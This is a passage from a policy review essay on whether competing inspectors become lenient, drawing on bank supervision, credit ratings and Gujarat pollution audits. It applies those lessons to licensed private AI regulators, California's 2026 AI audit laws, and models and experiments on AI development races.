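Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, a bank can't arrange to face the state's examiners in a bad year. If one supervisor consistently gives the same bank worse ratings than the other does, the difference must come mainly from the supervisor.

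Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors made 62 percent of the downgrades and state supervisors 38 percent. State supervisors made more of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was largest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

Banks responded to the stricter federal supervision. After federal examinations, they held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits. They didn't lend less, so the stricter supervision didn't visibly hurt borrowers, at least in the short run. Some banks began adjusting their books two quarters before the federal examiners were due.

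Banks were more likely to fail in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wide. An individual bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to become severely distressed later. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that lenient ratings delayed action that might have saved some banks, but they acknowledge that these patterns don't prove it.

The study gives less direct evidence about competition. State supervisors were softest when local unemployment was high, presumably because they wanted to protect local jobs, and states that spent more on training examiners were stricter. Both patterns could arise without states competing for banks. Agarwal and colleagues also did not find that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. States whose examiners often moved into private finance were stricter.

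Two other results fit competition better. First, state supervisors were especially lenient toward large banks, which pay them the most and can most easily afford to change charters. State fees rise with a bank's size, while the two federal agencies in the study charge nothing for examinations. But large banks employ more local people and are harder to examine, which could also explain the leniency. Second, states with more lenient supervisors attracted more new banks, though this doesn't show that the supervisors were lenient for that reason.

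Later researchers have used the difference between supervisors. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), for example, uses the rotation schedule to study how strict supervision early in the 2008 financial crisis affected banks.

### Banks that switch supervisors

A bank may have good reasons to change its supervisor. If it opens branches in several states, a national charter saves it from dealing with a different supervisor in each one. A small bank may prefer a state charter because the fees are lower and the paperwork is simpler.

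In *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), Richard Rosen found that many switches were benign. Banks that changed their federal supervisor generally earned higher returns afterwards without becoming more likely to fail. This fits Tiebout's idea that choice improves the match between providers and users. It also fits the idea that competition disciplines supervisors by reducing waste, if the old supervisor had imposed costs that did nothing for safety.

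Marcelo Rezende (2014) reached a less favorable conclusion in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*. He found that supervisors rated incoming banks better than similar banks they already supervised, and that banks that switched went on to fail more often than others with the same ratings. Both conclusions can be right, since a typical switch may be harmless even if some banks switch to escape scrutiny.

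The mortgage lender Countrywide seems to have been one of those. Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which reported that Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Its previous supervisors had been examining its property appraisals more closely and disliked one of its riskier types of mortgage.

The same office supervised Washington Mutual, whose fees made up more than a tenth of the office's revenue. The bank's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed it largely on delayed action and on conflict between the office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. If JPMorgan Chase hadn't taken over the bank, the failure would have used up the entire insurance fund. Other banks pay into that fund, so much of the cost would have fallen on firms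 that had no say in who supervised Washington Mutual.

Rosen's data end before this crisis. As with the rare accidents discussed earlier, a record of harmless switches is weak evidence about a failure that happens once in a generation. Congress abolished the thrift office in 2010 and made it harder for troubled banks to change charters.

### Credit ratings

Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually pay a credit rating agency to assess how likely they are to repay. Investors rely on the rating and want it to be accurate, but the company wants it to be favorable. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business, and lawmakers and regulators repeatedly called for more competition.

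A third agency, Fitch, then grew from roughly a tenth of the American corporate market in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this growth to study how the other two agencies responded. Fitch had gained more market share in some industries than in others, so they could compare ratings in industries where competition had increased a lot with those where it hadn't.

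As Fitch's market share grew, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default. This suggests that the ratings had become more generous and less informative, rather than rising just because companies had become safer.

The result depends on Fitch's growth being unrelated to other differences between industries. If Fitch won most of its business in industries where ratings would have been high anyway, its market share would be correlated with higher ratings without causing them. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) retested the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found that the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared once they controlled for such differences. This weakens the case that a third agency lowered standards,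 but it isn't evidence that Fitch's arrival improved ratings.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems because chance decides which firms face the new rules. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran one with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

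Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. Formal safeguards limited an audit team to 15 plants a year, barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reporting.

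A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid 24,000 on average, and some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Unlike New York's garages, auditors were free to compete on price, and they did so by skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half continued under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

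1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, so a plant couldn't shop for a friendly one.
2. **Fixed pay from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, whatever they reported.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
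4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In terms of the formula, random assignment removes *p*, because a plant can't dismiss its auditor. Back-checks raise *q*.

To measure cheating under the old system, the researchers also had engineers secretly recheck some of those plants near the end. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors had apparently made up readings that were legal but not suspiciously low. Nearly three quarters of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

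Across all pollutants, about 29 in every 100 readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The four changes cut this to about 5. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors.

When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The drop in pollution was mostly in water pollution.

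The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding the limit by less than 50 percent, but it did so more than 70 percent of the time when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and accurate inspections protected people only where the regulator was willing to act on them.

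### Why the experiment can't single out one change

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which change did the work. Testing each one separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone:

- If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks.
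- If auditors got higher pay without back-checks, they could keep the money or return part of it to the plant.
- If the researchers assigned auditors at random but left the old prices in place, the fee wouldn't cover a proper audit.

The evidence about pay for accuracy is weaker. When this pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants. But the researchers introduced it everywhere in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

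Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more than not measuring at all. An average auditor who used to make up the readings therefore earned less from each audit by becoming honest.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the back-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they consider these figures far from definitive.

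The result is good evidence that changing how an inspection market works can make inspectors more honest and firms cleaner. It doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the researchers changed how inspectors were paid and checked as well as how they were chosen.

### Where competition kept inspectors strict

Competing inspectors don't always become lenient. For most of the twentieth century, A.M. Best dominated the rating of American insurance companies. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that when Standard & Poor's entered, it demanded stronger finances than A.M. Best did for a similar rating. Insurers that were better than average for their A.M. Best rating tended to seek a rating from Standard & Poor's as well, presumably to show that they were stronger than others with the same A.M. Best rating.

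The insurers still paid for these ratings. But customers and brokers care whether an insurer will be able to pay claims, so a strong insurer gains by proving that it can. An easy rating would have been worth little to such a company, because weak insurers could have got it too.

Adding a rating agency that investors pay can also help. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, charges investors instead of the companies it rates. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Han Xia, 2014) compared Standard & Poor's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's ratings followed the companies' credit risk more closely. Companies still paid Standard & Poor's, but investors could now compare its ratings with independent ones.

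Investors' comparisons of credit ratings didn't remove the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Strobl and Xia, which compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who can catch a false pass | Who loses from it |
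|---|---|---|---|
| New York garage | The driver | The state, if it retests the car | People who breathe the exhaust |
| State bank supervisor | The bank, through fees | Federal supervisors, at the next examination | The deposit insurance fund, creditors and shareholders |
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The regulator, which rarely checked | People near the plant |
| Standard & Poor's, rating insurers | The insurer | Brokers and large customers, partly, by comparing agencies | Policyholders |
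| Egan-Jones | Investors | Investors, from prices and later defaults | Investors |

Competition worked better in the last two cases, where the people who relied on the result could compare inspectors and take their business elsewhere. A driver has no reason to look for a strict garage, and his neighbors can't choose one for him. Supervisors keep their ratings of banks confidential, so depositors can't reward a bank for passing a hard examination.

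Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices, although this wasn't enough to keep auditing there honest. They also note that an inspector with few rivals has more reason to protect its reputation, but that American experience with auditors and rating agencies shows this incentive isn't reliable without oversight.

An AI developer that chooses its own inspector has a reason to choose a strict one if a customer, such as a hospital, won't buy a system without a credible safety certificate and can tell strict inspectors from lax ones. The developer has less reason to choose a strict inspector for risks to people who aren't its customers, such as the use of its model in a cyberattack. Plans for competing private AI regulators therefore need some way to penalize inspectors that pass systems they should have failed.

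Back-checks are one possibility, but they only work if a second inspector can reproduce the result. In Gujarat the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, against a legal limit. Similarly, an AI inspector can repeat a standard test on the same version of a model. Checking a judgment about whether a developer manages its risks well is harder, and the bank supervisors disagreed most about that kind of judgment.

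## Licensed private regulators for AI

A government could let private inspectors compete and still keep them strict by licensing them and revoking the licenses of those that pass unsafe systems. Hadfield and Clark (2026), who first published the idea in 2019, propose such a system for AI in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers the system would regulate.

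Licensed private regulators are meant to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a goal such as "safe AI" into specific tests. AI companies have that knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear.

In their system, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve that target. Every developer must sign a contract with one of them and pay its fees, but can switch to another. The private regulator can write rules, monitor the developer and impose fines, so it has much more power than the auditors in Gujarat.

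### What the license holds fixed

Developers would choose regulators by cost and efficiency. A regulator that automatically scans driving data for risky maneuvers, for example, might charge less than one that sends out inspectors. Hadfield and Clark expect potential profits to attract engineers and investors to such tools, which they doubt governments would build themselves. If they are right, competition will make safety rules less wasteful.

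The license requires the same result from all regulators, so they wouldn't compete on how well they protect the public. This works only if the government can tell whether a regulator has achieved that result. Suppose the government allows one injury per million miles, and the cars that a regulator oversees drive 50 million miles a year. If those cars injure 100 people in a year, when the limit is 50, the regulator has clearly failed and can lose its license.

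In Hadfield and Clark's main example for advanced AI, governments want to reduce the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. This risk is harder to measure. Private firms would "red-team" each model by trying to get dangerous help from it. A panel of experts would license the firms whose testing justifies high confidence that the model is safe from this misuse.

Since such attacks are very rare, the panel would have to judge the testing methods instead of counting attacks. Hadfield and Clark expect the panel to develop more specific requirements over time. Until then, two firms could hold the same license even though one tests much less thoroughly, and developers would have a reason to hire the less thorough firm.

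### Capture and lax oversight

Hadfield and Clark recognize that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and they cite two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors, and no government formally supervised them. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator spent far too little on oversight, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported.

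Their main remedy is a credible threat to suspend or revoke the private regulators' licenses. The government would have to check results itself, for instance by auditing random samples of a bank's transactions or trying to break into a drone's software. They think this may be easier than regulating developers directly, because the government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Private regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheat to win clients.

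To keep the market competitive, Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy for AI companies to switch regulators. But easier switching gives regulators more reason to be lenient, and competition may push fees down until a license is worth too little for a regulator to fear losing it.

The market for regulating the most advanced models may be too small to sustain competition. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators. Each developer would also provide a large part of its regulator's income, as Washington Mutual did for the Office of Thrift Supervision. If only two regulators were left, the government would probably hesitate to close one. Hadfield and Clark also concede that their system can't make up for a government's lack of will to regulate.

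### A simulated market

How the government pays private regulators can determine whether they do their job. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this by simulating a market of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies.

Each regulator first decides whether to be thorough or lax. In the main example, a thorough regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, but being thorough costs it 1 unit per company. A lax regulator avoids this cost but catches no unsafe companies.

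In the model, companies see which kind of regulator they face and then compete in pairs to be first with a new AI system. A company that skips safety work develops its system 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster. If its regulator catches it, the company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. Companies can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when their regulator is thorough. Over time, regulators and companies tend to copy peers who earn more.

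Bova and colleagues consider three ways for the government to pay regulators:

- **Flat pay:** the regulator receives a fixed amount for each company, whatever happens.
- **Bounty:** the regulator receives money only when it catches an unsafe company.
- **Vigilant pay:** the regulator receives a fixed amount, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe conduct.

With a payment of 1.2 per company, their formulas give these average earnings for a thorough regulator, followed by those for a lax one:

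| How companies behave | Flat pay | Bounty | Vigilant pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Never safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Flat pay gives regulators no reason to be thorough, because a lax one always earns 1 more. With a bounty, the government pays only for results, but companies that can recognize a thorough regulator behave safely when they have one, so that regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 2, a thorough regulator would earn 0.2 while companies never behaved safely, but it would lose 1 once they adapted. In the simulation, regulators stopped investing in detection and companies skipped safety work, as they would without regulators.

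Vigilant pay works better because it rewards regulators for deterring unsafe conduct as well as for catching it. When companies adapt to their regulator, those under a thorough regulator act safely, so the regulator keeps its payment. A lax regulator loses its payment because its companies act unsafely. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough.

Even so, some regulators in the simulation remained lax. If companies are always safe, a lax regulator keeps its payment and saves the cost of checking. Some regulators then stop checking, and unsafe conduct can return.

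Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government regulator that was equally good at detecting unsafe conduct. The government deterred more of the conduct that society would want to prevent, but it also slowed companies down in many cases where the risk was worth taking. The private regulators slowed companies down in fewer of these cases because they stopped investing where detection didn't change what companies did. This advantage matters less if AI accidents seriously harm outsiders, because too much regulation is then less of a concern than too little.

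The model assumes that the government discovers everything a lax regulator misses. If it discovers only a share *d* of these cases, being thorough pays only when

*g* × *d* > 1

where *g* is the payment and 1 is the extra cost of being thorough. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83 percent of the cases. With a payment of 5, anything over 20 percent would be enough, but the government would spend about four times as much.

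The model also assigns each company a regulator, so a strict regulator can't lose clients to a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect real companies would pay more for a regulator they thought would judge them favorably. The government would then need to offer a larger payment to offset this. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how to pay regulators than about what happens when they compete for clients.

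### What California enacted

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on independent evaluation of AI models, CIO Dive reported. Together they create a much weaker system than the one Hadfield and Clark propose.

The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides for independent verification organizations. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating them. Companies, nonprofits and universities that audit AI systems can apply. Applicants propose their own tests and metrics, and the agency considers whether each applicant has enough expertise and independence. The law doesn't require the agency to set a safety result that every organization must achieve.

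Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations. A developer that wants an assessment can choose its assessor and pay it reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the outcome. An assessment gives the developer some help in court, because the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its AI system.

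The second law covers anyone who audits whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell these audits without registering. Auditors can't seek a job with a client during an audit, and they can't audit a company if a financial interest would likely impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the state's attorney general.

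The agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

SB 813 began much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early draft in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. A later draft dropped this presumption. Another draft, which a California Assembly committee analyzed, would have had a state commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for best practice, but legislators dropped the commission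 too.

The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. But because any certificate would have brought the same protection, it would also have given them a reason to choose the most lenient body. Under the enacted law, a court can consider how thorough an audit was, which makes a lenient one less useful. But the change also gives developers less reason to get an audit at all.

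### How the design compares

| Feature | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | California's laws |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inspector | The developer must choose a licensed one | The developer may choose one or none |
| Payment | The developer pays | The developer pays, but not according to the result |
| Required result | The government sets it | SB 813 sets none |
| Checks on inspectors | The government audits the results they achieve | The agency reviews applications and can investigate complaints |
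| Penalty for a bad inspector | It can lose its license and its business | It can lose its designation or its place on the registry |

California's ban on paying by result stops a developer from openly buying a favorable report. But the developer can still hire a different organization next time, and the threat of losing customers was enough to make New York's garages lenient. SB 813 also requires none of the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, such as random assignment and back-checks.

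Because assessment is voluntary in California, a developer can leave a strict organization for a more lenient one or skip assessment entirely. Losing its designation may also do an organization little harm, since developers don't need a designated organization to release a model. An organization that lost its designation but stayed on the registry could still sell audits.

Designation would be worth more if customers insisted on it, but customers would need a way to compare organizations. The law, as published by GovBuddy, requires each designated organization to send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods. The organization doesn't have to report whether the systems it assessed later caused accidents, though that information would be more useful for judging how strict it is.

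An audit can also be only as demanding as the rules it checks. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor can find out whether a developer follows its framework, but the developer decides what the framework requires.

### What markets can't supply

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that private verification also needs four things that only a government can provide. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the organization that the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the bill. The four are:

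1. Democratic legitimacy, because deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of innovation is a choice about values.
2. Minimum requirements that bind every developer.
3. Liability rules that determine who is responsible for harm.
4. The power to license verification organizations and revoke their licenses.

California has provided a version of the fourth, but SB 813 sets no minimum requirements for developers and changes their liability only slightly. A developer that pays for a thorough assessment can therefore lose business to one that skips it. Hadfield and Freedman also warn that self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules by making an industry look accountable. Voluntary verification might have the same effect.

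Some proponents of licensed private regulators expect demand for verification to come partly from insurers, who could charge verified developers less, and from governments and companies that buy only verified systems. Insurers would favor strict verifiers if they had to pay for accidents that resulted from relying on lax ones. But insurers need clear liability rules before they can price the risk, so their demand also depends on government action.

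Verification could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark propose that each country decide which private regulators to accept, though they admit that developers might lobby a country to accept a regulator it had rejected. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that governments could let in any developer whose verifier is licensed by a country in a trusted network. This would help countries that can't afford to license verifiers themselves.

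But such a network would be a form of mutual recognition, so Sinn's objection applies. Developers could use one country's lenient verifiers to enter every market in the network. The other members would need to be able to check that country's verifiers and stop recognizing its licenses.

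## Models and experiments on competing AI developers

Rivals influence how careful a developer is, as do inspectors and regulators. Nobody can observe how careful a real developer would have chosen to be without rivals, so researchers have built simple models of that choice and, more recently, paid people to play one as a game.

### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

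Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. It gains by doing this if

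*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*)

where *s* is the leader's safety level. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, that is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

More teams make this worse because the best two of five teams are usually closer together than the best two of two. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

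| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge adds to the risk because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how little safety it must give up to win. Without that knowledge, it can't target its risk-taking in this way.

Neither effect always holds. If the teams know nothing and enmity is only 0.5, the risk stays at zero with two, three or four teams. If they know only their own capability and barely mind losing (*μ* = 1, *e* = 0.1), a third team slightly lowers the risk, from 39 to 38 percent, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can be more cautious. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 56 to 42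 percent, because a leader that sees it is far ahead can slow down.

The model includes no customers, and the first team to finish wins everything. It fits a contest for one decisive breakthrough better than a market in which several developers sell similar products for years.

### When a race needs a rule

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, who also worked on the simulated market of private regulators, and colleagues, examines whether such a race always calls for regulation. In their model, developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work, and tend to copy peers who earn more. Unsafe work is faster, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a setback.

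If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, two unsafe developers finish a race sooner than two safe ones. In a short race where the final prize matters much more than earnings along the way, they therefore earn 1.5 times as much per month if nothing goes wrong. They are better off than if both were safe as long as the chance of a setback is below a third.

But unsafe work can spread even when the risk is much higher. If half of all developers are safe, a safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. On average, the unsafe developer wins three times as much and wins it 1.5 times as fast, so it earns 4.5 times as much before accounting for setbacks. Safe developers do better only if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/4.5, or about 78 percent.

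The effect of a safety rule therefore depends on the risk:

- Below 33 percent, it slows down work that the developers are better off doing quickly.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, it helps, because developers would all gain from being safe but competition rewards the unsafe ones.
- Above 78 percent, it is needless, because safe work pays better anyway.

Han and his colleagues found that, under some conditions in long races, a regulator should encourage more risk-taking. But these thresholds are based only on developers' gains and losses. If a setback also hurts people outside the companies, a rule becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk, and developers may still choose unsafe work when the risk is far too high for everyone else.

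### A weak rule can lower safety

In both of these models, the developers are rivals, but many AI products come from two firms that depend on each other. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarizes doctors' notes. A large developer supplies the general-purpose model, and a medical software company adapts it.

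Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled what happens when a government sets a minimum safety standard for one or both firms. The order of moves is important:

1. The government announces the standard.
2. The general-purpose developer decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add.
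4. The firms sell the product and share the revenue.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

The simplest version includes only safety. Let *a* be the safety level that the developer reaches and *b* the level of the finished product. Revenue equals *b*, and the firms split it equally. Their profits are then

developer: *b*/2 − *a*²/100

specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²/100

so each further improvement costs more than the last. The table uses the costs and minimum standards from an example by Laufer and colleagues, scaled up by 100, and keeps the equal split throughout.

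| Minimum standard | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 49 for the specialist only | 0 | 49 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 for the developer, 100 for the specialist | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 25 to whatever level the developer has reached. The developer invests too, because otherwise the product would reach only 25. Under a rule that the product must reach 49, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to do all the work or give up its revenue. The specialist does the work because a very small profit is still better than none.

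The loss of safety in this example is tiny, but it can be larger. With these costs, the developer stops investing once the specialist's minimum exceeds 37.5. A minimum of 38 would therefore reduce final safety from 50 to 38, even though the product exceeded 38 without any rule.

A strong rule on the specialist alone doesn't lower safety. A minimum of 100 would still produce a final safety level of 100, but the developer would reach only about 29 and make a profit of 41, while the specialist would make no profit. A rule on the specialist alone backfires when the minimum is at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. Laufer and colleagues found that a rule on the developer alone never backfires, and that letting the firms renegotiate how they share revenue doesn't remove the problem.

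### How a shared standard can help both firms

In the last row of the table, both firms earn more when the government forces them to spend more. They could have chosen those investments without a rule, but each firm pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half of the extra revenue, so both invest too little.

A promise wouldn't solve this. If the firms agree to reach 50 and then 100, and the developer keeps its word, the specialist does best by stopping at 75, which raises its profit from 25 to about 31 and cuts the developer's to 12.5. The developer expects this and doesn't invest 50. A standard that binds both firms prevents the specialist from stopping early, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

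This argument for coordination depends on buyers paying for safety, but not on harm to outsiders. In the example, each extra unit of safety brings in an extra unit of revenue. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule could not make the product less safe. A strict rule would only cost the firms money, and they would have no reason to welcome it.

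The model also has only one general-purpose developer. A specialist that could switch to a rival with a safer base model would be harder to exploit, so competition between developers might prevent some of the backfiring. Laufer and his co-authors didn't test this in their example. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model "is not a measure of any existing law".

### People in a simulated race

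Models assume that developers respond to incentives in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, checked how people behave in a similar race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covered 338 people with an average age of 28, about 44 percent of them from South Africa.

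The researchers paired participants, who each played a company in a "technological race". In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's previous choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward.

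In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose the unsafe option half the time faced a 30 percent chance.

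| Maximum risk | Expected points each, both always safe | Expected points each, both always unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, pairs would have done much better by staying safe, yet people chose unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They had also expected attitudes to risk, measured by people's choice of gamble in a separate task, to affect how often people chose unsafe, but found no significant effect. They added the 10 percent group after seeing early results, and its higher rate of unsafe choices was only just statistically significant.

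The payoffs may help explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. A player who makes one unsafe move finishes half a step ahead of one who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one move carries a 10 percent chance of a setback, but the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. For the same reason, always being safe isn't a stable strategy in the researchers' model of the game.

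### The rival's last move and falling behind

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. In one analysis the odds were about 2.4 times as high, equivalent to going from a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

This might mean that people responded to recklessness with recklessness, but some pairs may have contained two reckless people. The researchers' planned statistical model allowed for such differences between pairs, and it showed a smaller effect that just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

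The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared, and players who were ahead were if anything more likely to choose unsafe again, perhaps because people who often choose unsafe tend to get ahead.

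Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy successful strategies, including two that repeat the rival's last move. The model reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but it fit best when players paid little attention to which strategies succeeded. When they copied success more closely, unsafe play almost vanished at the highest risk, which didn't happen among the human players.

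The experiment supports the idea that unsafe choices can spread from one competitor to another even when both would gain from caution. It can't show how much competition contributes, because every participant had a rival. It also provides little evidence of how strong the effect is among real developers, which have staff, regulators, reputations and far more than £2 at stake, so their conduct has to be studied directly. The game also left out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason to worry about a race.

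### Customers who can recognize safety

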